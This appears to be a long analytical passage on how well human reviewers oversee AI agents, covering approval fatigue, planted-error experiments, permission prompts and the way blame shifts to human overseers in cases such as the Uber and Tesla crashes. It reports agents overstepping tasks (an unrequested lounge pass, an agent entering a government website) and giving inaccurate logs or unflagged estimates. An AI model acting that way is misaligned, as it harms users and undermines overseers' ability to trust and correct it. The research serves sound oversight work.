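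In a 2023 study, forty clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans, and AI prevented far more errors than it caused. The clinicians' accuracy rose from about 87% without AI to about 96% with it, which means errors fell from roughly 130 per 1,000 scans to 40. According to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI, or about 18 per 1,000 scans.

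In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He found that people mostly could not do the oversight the policies expected, and that the policies gave governments a false sense of security about faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. Green was mainly writing about tools such as risk scores, where an official sees one prediction about one person.

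### What a reviewer of an agent can see

A radiologist can compare the suggestion with the scan, but the pharmacy's clerk sees much less of the relevant information. Before the agent proposes a parcel, it may have read an email, looked up the customer, chosen between two prescriptions and worked out the quantity. If it opened the wrong customer's record, every later step can look correct, and the clerk sees a normal order for the wrong person.

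The clerk could read the agent's log, but this is of limited help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In one of them, employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

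Participants found the logs wordy and repetitive. Logs can also be wrong. One participant ordering a pizza read that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

Permission prompts often show a command without showing what it will do. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 reports, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31. In 80 reports, users had let the agent approve its own actions, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

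A reviewer who spots a problem still needs a way to stop the agent. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 20 had a documented pause or stop function. Six often ran with no human involved during the task, for example when a new email triggered them.

### What people do with permission prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions to the operating system).

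Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives figures from February 2026. New users let the agent do everything without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of the agent's work steps. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, they replace the gate with a switch. That is plausible, but the figures don't measure whether users interrupt at the right moments. An interruption may prevent a disaster, or the user may only have changed their mind about a minor detail.

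A 97% approval rate is consistent with both careful and careless review. If 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects exactly those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the harmful ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, we need to know which requests were harmful.

Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This suggests that people can be critical when they understand what they are reviewing. However, people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so attention may not explain the whole gap between plans and requests.

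Evidence from open-source software has a similar problem. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. Over up to seven months, they compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 30.1% | 36.8% |
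| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait before a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The figures for comments compare the first tenth of reviews with the last tenth. The code changes stayed about the same size. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

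Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also attract fewer comments. All the agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues admit they had no direct measure of the code's quality. The results are consistent with approval fatigue, but they would look roughly the same if the agents had improved.

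How closely people supervise an agent also depends a lot on the person. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. 13% let the agent work independently even on planning, and 12% supervised it closely even on testing. A company that requires "human review" may therefore get quite different amounts of it from different employees.

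### Experiments with known errors

Experiments avoid the main problem with field data, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Four recent ones involved agents.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. In a separate study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

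In another study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people an agent's finished answers in three different displays and asked whether the answers were correct. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software jobs supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action.

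| Experiment | People | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | Dangerous commands | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Hidden defects in code | 39% (28 of 71, counting only defects they fixed) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Wrong answers from a web agent | 39% to 65%, depending on the display |
| Yan | 34 | Actions beyond the task | 59.6% |

Effort only partly explains the differences in the table. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action and still did better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants could see the problem in the request itself, since a lounge pass was obviously not part of the task. But 88% of them let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have thought this was a good idea. The 59.6% therefore partly measures what people were willing to accept.

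Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is fairly direct evidence of approval fatigue. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. A developer protecting their own customer database would probably block more than the testers did, though it is hard to guess how much more.

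In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the hidden defect. Asking reviewers whether they are sure would therefore do little to reveal missed errors. Time spent was a better guide, since programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. The share of defects fixed also rose with skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

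A better display may not help much. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The results below are in standard deviations, with 0.2 usually counting as small and 0.8 as large:

- People found errors faster (0.65).
- They were hardly more accurate (0.18).
- When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

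The study had 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. But a manager who saw only faster reviews and happier reviewers would wrongly conclude that the new interface had made review safer.

Recent medical research also finds that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved diagnoses, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were alone. Training may reduce the effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small randomised simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that the odds of automation bias were about 11 times lower among those with more training. The mammogram study suggests that even long experience does not remove the bias.

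### Whether agents wear down their reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use: "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The better a machine works, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over in the rare and difficult cases that need the most practice.

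By this argument, the pharmacy's clerks would stop comparing strengths themselves and slowly lose the skill, because the agent prepares nearly every order. They would also lose track of developments such as a doctor's recent change to a standard dose, because they see only finished proposals. They would start taking shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it reads well. If the developer then trains the agent on their approvals, the agent may become better at producing explanations that tired clerks accept, whether or not the orders are right.

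The separate steps are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' own accounts and on research about other uses of AI, including a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Testing the argument directly would require planting errors in the same reviewers' queues over many months. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but that is fatigue, which a break might cure, while lost skill would take longer to restore. Dissanayake and colleagues found an improvement in the short term. Their programmers fixed 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing the results of the first.

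Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their first reason is that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent prompts them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The second reason is more convincing, because a clerk who has learned where last year's model made mistakes may look in the wrong places this year.

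Their remedies include changes to both the software and the work:

- Reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"
- Software checks whatever needs no judgement, and people review related actions together.
- Managers track review times and disagreement rates, and plant known errors.
- Reviewers regularly do the underlying job without AI.
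- Breaks, rotation and shifts limit how long anyone reviews.
- Reviewers don't have volume targets and don't benefit from what they approve.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people start to work towards whatever their manager measures. For example, a clerk who is expected to reject enough orders can reject a few harmless ones to meet that expectation.

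Yan's experiment also suggests that people who see fewer prompts don't necessarily review them more carefully. A second group of 35 people could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for those asked to approve every action, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. They set 114 of their 140 rules to have the agent ask each time. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. Setting rules may have made them feel that the risk was already under control, but Yan did not test this. Assignment also wasn't fully random, because later recruits all went into the rules group.

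### Where reviewers do improve results

Human reviewers can catch some errors. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers readily noticed faulty code when an automatic check failed visibly. They were also more alert just afterwards. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that visible warnings work well and that their effect wears off quickly.

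Trials in which AI helps doctors have given mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning and a later one in which decisions about patient care improved modestly. Gains may be larger when doctors get training or work through a case with the AI. Because GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, these trials are better evidence of how people use AI advice than of how good that advice is now.

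Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A pharmacist who reads smudged prescriptions more accurately than the agent will therefore probably improve its results, while a less accurate clerk may overrule it mostly when it is right. As agents improve, fewer reviewers will be more accurate than the agent, unless they know something it does not, such as what the patient said on the phone.

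### 300 approvals in a six-hour shift

Even a skilled reviewer needs enough time to catch errors. Suppose the pharmacy gives one clerk 300 proposed actions in a six-hour shift. Without breaks, the clerk has 72 seconds for each, which is plenty for a refund. But suppose a proper check of a prescription, including the customer's record, takes four minutes. At that rate, checking all 300 would take 20 hours, so the pharmacy would need four clerks. One clerk could properly check 90 and would have to approve the other 210 unseen.

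The pharmacy could also divide the time unevenly. If 270 of the actions are routine and take 20 seconds each, they take an hour and a half in total, which leaves nine minutes for each of the remaining 30. This is a much better use of the same shift, provided the dangerous mistakes are among the 30. But if the agent decides which orders are routine, an order it has misunderstood could easily end up among the 270.

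### When review catches enough, and who measures it

The evidence suggests that a reviewer catches a useful share of errors if the reviewer:

- can see what an action will do, not just the command or the agent's explanation
- could do the task without the agent
- has time for a proper check and does not review for long stretches
- can stop or reverse the action
- finds out later which errors got through.

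Researchers have mostly tested these conditions one at a time, so their combined effect is uncertain. The catch rate needed depends on the stakes. With the pharmacy's invented figures, review of the riskiest actions pays for itself when the catch rate is above 25%. Reviewers like Yan's would therefore be worth their wages, but reviewers like Anthropic's testers would not.

Waiting for an agent to make mistakes is too slow a way to measure how well reviewers catch them. If a pharmacy's agent picks the wrong strength of a drug once in 10,000 orders, a clerk who reviews 300 orders a day will see such an error about once every 33 shifts, which gives the pharmacy only a handful of cases a year to judge the clerk by. If the pharmacy planted three wrong orders in every shift, it would have about 60 cases a month. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, with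 software that blocks the planted actions before they take effect. It also suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting how many actions each person may review in a given period and reserving some decisions for people so that they stay in practice.

Counting clicks is a poor way to judge how carefully someone reviews work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of their time on the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who did not fix it. The programmers who fixed it may have been reading or thinking, which a manager looking at an activity log could mistake for idleness.

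There is plenty of advice on how to measure reviewers, but little public evidence that deployers follow it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces, and that most experiments use artificial tasks. Anthropic's large test covered hired testers, not employees of the companies that use its agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that if approval has become a formality, the agent is already working more independently than the firm's policy states. The firm has no good way to find out whether this has happened without planted errors or something similar.

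## Who is blamed when a human approved the action

Whenever the pharmacy's clerks fail to stop a harmful action, the record shows that a clerk approved it. When a patient falls ill, the lawyer, the manager and the local newspaper can use that record to name the clerk. A reviewer can therefore shield an organisation by taking the blame for a decision, as well as by taking the decision outside the scope of a law such as Article 22 of the GDPR.

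### Elish's argument

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human overseer of an automated system often takes the blame for what it did, despite having had little control over it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the overseer protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators wrongly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The repair of a clogged pipe had set off the accident, and managers had known about trouble with that pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error",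 by which they meant the operators.

Another example is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly. One of them pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot began to do so, the warning started again. Airbus had already begun replacing these sensors because of icing, but not yet on this plane. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

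Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots contribute to this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under those rules. The pharmacy's software supplier would be using the same reasoning if it argued that it had only sold a tool for proposing orders.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when reporters need a cause before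 anyone has studied the machine.

These cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Operators made serious mistakes at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, and official investigators also described wider causes of both accidents. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

### Employees, customers and independent professionals

Blaming the reviewer helps some organisations more than others in court. A pharmacy gains little by blaming the clerk who approved an AI agent's action, because vicarious liability makes it pay for an employee's carelessness. If it argues that the clerk should have noticed the mistake, it comes close to admitting the patient's claim.

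In theory, the pharmacy could then demand the money from the clerk, though few clerks could pay 300,000 euros. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an English employer's insurer made such a claim against a lorry driver who had reversed into his father, a colleague. British insurers later agreed not to bring these claims in ordinary cases, and California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs.

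Blaming a junior employee can still save a company money. Many US states allow punitive damages against an employer for an employee's wrong only if management took part in it or approved it. The pharmacy would therefore rather have a jury blame the clerk than the manager who allowed 20 seconds per parcel.

A company is better protected when the person supervising its product is a customer, such as the driver of a partly automated car, than when that person is an employee. Companies are not vicariously liable for their customers, so where each careless party owes only its own share of the damages, a customer's mistake reduces what the company pays.

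An independent professional owes the injured person a separate duty of care. For example, many doctors in American hospitals are not employees, and the hospital is often not liable for their mistakes, although courts make exceptions when patients reasonably believe the doctor is hospital staff. The doctor's role may also protect the manufacturer from liability. In most US states, a drug company can meet its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor, and companies that make medical AI will probably argue that the same rule applies to them. Doctors usually carry malpractice insurance, so the patient can at least sue someone who is likely to be able to pay damages.

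Sometimes the professional deserves the blame. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending the decisions after the other side could not find them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had enough control to prevent the error, because they could have looked up the decisions in a few minutes.

Even when an employer pays the damages, some kinds of blame stay with the employee. A pharmacy, for example, cannot serve a criminal sentence or lose a professional licence in its pharmacist's place. It can also dismiss the pharmacist, which may satisfy the public that somebody has dealt with the problem.

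### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking.

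Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash. Police found that her phone had been streaming a television talent show, but she said she had been checking the car's display. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's risk assessment and supervision of drivers had contributed. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

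The consequences were very unequal:

- Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks.
- In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part.
- In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

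Only the driver faced charges. Elish notes that Tempe's police chief told a reporter soon after the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charging the driver. The NTSB published its first findings about the software two months later.

Htin calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" and explains her distraction as a normal result of passively watching a system that mostly works. That explanation would be more convincing if her eyes had only drifted, but she had a phone that she should have put away. She also had a working brake and a clear view of her task, so she had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Still, managers at Uber chose to remove the second driver, delay the braking and leave the recordings unwatched. Vasquez could not have changed those decisions, yet she is the only person convicted.

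Having a driver, Vasquez, in the car did not spare Uber from paying the family. She may have drawn some of the public anger. The prosecutor gave no detailed reasons for clearing the company, so we cannot know whether her presence affected that decision.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control.

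McGee was Tesla's customer, so Tesla was not liable for his carelessness. Tesla's lawyers had argued this successfully before. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla at all. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victims had not been in the car.

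On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The sums below come from Reuters (2025), except McGee's share, which is calculated from the percentages.

| | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims | 129 million |
| McGee's 67% of it | about 86 million |
| Tesla's 33% of it | about 43 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | 200 million |
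| Total that Tesla owes | about 243 million |

McGee was not a defendant, so the judgment does not require him to pay his 86 million dollar share. ConsumerAffairs' *Jury blames Tesla software in Florida death* reports that he had already settled with the Benavides family, but few drivers could pay more than a small part of such a sum. To that extent, assigning blame to the driver protected Tesla. The victims lose most of the compensation the jury thought they deserved, and they recover more than 129 million dollars only if the punitive damages are upheld.

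The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because:

- it let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one
- it had no camera to check whether the driver was watching the road
- it did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane.

The first two complaints are about the human supervisor. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, testified that rival systems from GM and Ford tracked drivers' eyes, while Tesla's only required drivers to touch the wheel occasionally. On this argument, a company that relies on its customers to supervise a machine has to expect some of them to stop paying attention, and design for it.

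In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that he neither read nor followed its warnings, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so liability would discourage companies from offering such features. This argument is somewhat persuasive for automatic braking, which can cause crashes by braking when nothing is there, but much less so for a camera that checks the driver's eyes.

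Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Florida. In July, business and insurance groups supporting Tesla argued in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the omitted features were not customary in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

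Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla itself owes, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce them from 200 million dollars to about 128 million. If the jury had put all the fault on Tesla, the limit would have been 387 million and would not have reduced the punitive damages. McGee's share of the blame would therefore save Tesla about 86 million dollars in compensation and another 72 million in punitive damages.

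### What mock jurors make of a radiologist's mistake

Researchers have tested how AI affects the blame a professional receives. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing. The radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain or a lung cancer, depending on the version. The researchers also varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

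| Missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed it | 50% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed | 73% |

The results for lung cancer were similar. 64% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the tumour, and 79% did when the AI had found it. The gap between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, so making the same mistake as the AI gives a radiologist little or no protection. But a radiologist who overrules a correct AI is clearly worse off than one who never used it.

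This gives reviewers a reason to agree with the machine. If the pharmacy's clerk is unsure about an order but approves it, and the agent was wrong, both missed the error. If the clerk blocks it and the agent was right, the clerk has overruled a correct system and a patient may go without medicine. Approving is therefore the safer way for the clerk to avoid blame. Htin describes social workers who use predictive algorithms as having no safe choice at all, since people blame them for ignoring the data after a tragedy and for enforcing bias when they follow the data.

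An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who received advice from an AI and chose a drug dose that harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, the doctor got no similar benefit from rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

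Information about the AI's errors can reduce the effect. In the brain bleed case, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to about half when participants learned that many of the AI's alarms were false. Firms that measure their agent's error rates would therefore have useful evidence to show a jury in the reviewer's defense.

Blame also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up experiment, Bernstein's team again described a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. About 53% did when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, though the patient's injury was the same.

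Reading first without AI is also a remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose for automation bias, so the legal incentive here may favour better review. But it takes longer, and a firm could make up the time by shortening each reading. The pharmacy could have its clerk click "checked" before the agent's proposal appears and "approved" afterwards, and the two clicks might persuade a jury that the review was careful even if both readings were brief.

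Each of these participants judged short written stories on their own. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

### How people divide blame between a human and a machine

Participants in the radiology experiments judged only the doctor. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues compared the human with the machine in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). Participants read about cars that a human and a machine controlled together, one driving and the other able to step in. When only one of them made a mistake that killed a pedestrian, participants mainly blamed that one. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Both also make mistakes in Version A of the pharmacy case, where the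 agent proposes the wrong strength and the clerk fails to stop it.

People don't generally judge machines leniently. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du found that participants judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equivalent crash caused by a human, and also held the automation's creators responsible. The two findings are consistent if a company gets the most blame when its machine fails alone and much less when a person could have prevented the failure.

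People may be blamed for an AI's mistake even if they had no realistic chance to prevent it. In *The Existence of Manual Mode Increases Human Blame for AI Mistakes* (2024), Mads Arnestad and colleagues found that participants blamed users more when a machine had a manual mode, even when the users had no time to switch to it. A stop button that nobody could press in time may therefore shift blame towards the person next to it without improving safety. The same experiments showed that people like having a manual mode, so a company can add one without intending to shift blame.

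### Sixteen workers who explain decisions they did not make

Blame can also reach employees who approved nothing. For a paper at a November 2026 conference in Osaka, Christine Lee, Min Kyung Lee and Bilge Mutlu interviewed 16 US workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, for about an hour and a half each. All had regularly used an AI decision-support system for at least three months. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes the paper in detail.

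The researchers found that AI played three different roles:

- As an assistant, it advised a professional, such as a clinician, who still made the decision.
- As an arbiter, it made the decision itself, for example on a loan, and the worker explained the result to the customer.
- As a manager, it set schedules or allocated work. Workers could depart from its output, but had to justify doing so.

The mismatch between accountability and authority was greatest for workers who dealt with an arbiter. One in finance said the system decides, but "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." These workers wanted explanations they could pass on, including what the customer could change to get a different answer. They also wanted a way to report circumstances the system could not detect, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency.

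In Bovens's terms, the customer can question the loan officer, but the loan officer can neither explain the decision nor correct it, so the bank looks more accountable than it is. The clerk's problem is different because the clerk can at least stop the parcel. Longer review times would not help a loan officer who has no say in the decision.

The study is small, and the researchers chose contrasting cases rather than a representative sample. They did not interview managers, engineers or customers. Most of the roles were tied to particular industries, so it is hard to tell whether the AI's role or the industry made the difference. The interviews also don't show that employers punished anyone for the system's mistakes. But a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which SmarterArticles also covers, found workers in a similar position. Having to explain decisions tended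 to push those workers into going along with the AI if they had no chance to learn from whoever received the explanation.

### The advice to name a human

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked their panel of AI experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 10% were neutral and 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

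Many of those who agreed worried that companies would use an agent's supposed autonomy to avoid responsibility. Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, described the result as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala, of the United Nations University, strongly disagreed, arguing that treating agents as autonomous decision makers does not necessarily make governance fail. Katia Walsh, of the investment firm Apollo, would not treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are high but thought doing so might be fine elsewhere.

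Some of this disagreement may be about words. A firm can let an agent decide which refunds to grant and still accept that it owes the money, which is roughly how contract law already treats automated promises. The vote polled invited experts for their opinions, so it provides no evidence about which firms' governance has failed.

The panel's organisers then recommended that firms "name a human accountable for every decision" and govern the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it, so that responsibility remains shared. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is far easier than governing a system well, and that a court or a newspaper will look for the name first.

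The pharmacy can most easily name the clerk, because the software records the clerk's name with every approval. But the clerk cannot explain why the agent chose the wrong strength, change how the agent works or compensate the patient. The experiments suggest that naming the clerk would also draw blame away from the agent, and perhaps from the firms behind it. Naming the clerk 180 times an hour would follow the advice exactly but make the pharmacy less accountable in practice.

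The advice is much better if the person named is the manager who chose the agent, set its limits and decided how long each review should take. That manager can explain these decisions and change them. They don't need to have seen the individual parcel, so the pharmacy can name them in version B as well.

British financial regulation already works roughly like this. Since 2016, banks have had to assign their main areas of business to named senior managers. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. A regulator later fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the main supplier was ready. Regulators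 also fined TSB £48.65 million, and the bank compensated its customers, so the company still paid even though Abarca was held responsible.

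## What happened where per-action approval was removed

Few firms have published what happened after they stopped approving an AI agent's actions one by one. Older automated systems have a longer record, although most were far simpler than an agent. In Australia and Michigan, governments let software decide that benefit recipients owed money. In share trading and driverless cars, lawmakers have had time to settle which firm answers for an action no person approved. The best-documented case involving an AI agent is from 2026, when one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website.

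### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The government compares the earnings people report with what their employers tell the tax office, since a mismatch can mean it overpaid someone. Before 2015, compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. The government demanded money back only after this review. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) contains the overview from the royal commission that later investigated what replaced this system.

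Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, removed most of this work. The government sent people the tax office's figure for their income and told them to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, or just confirmed the figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters.

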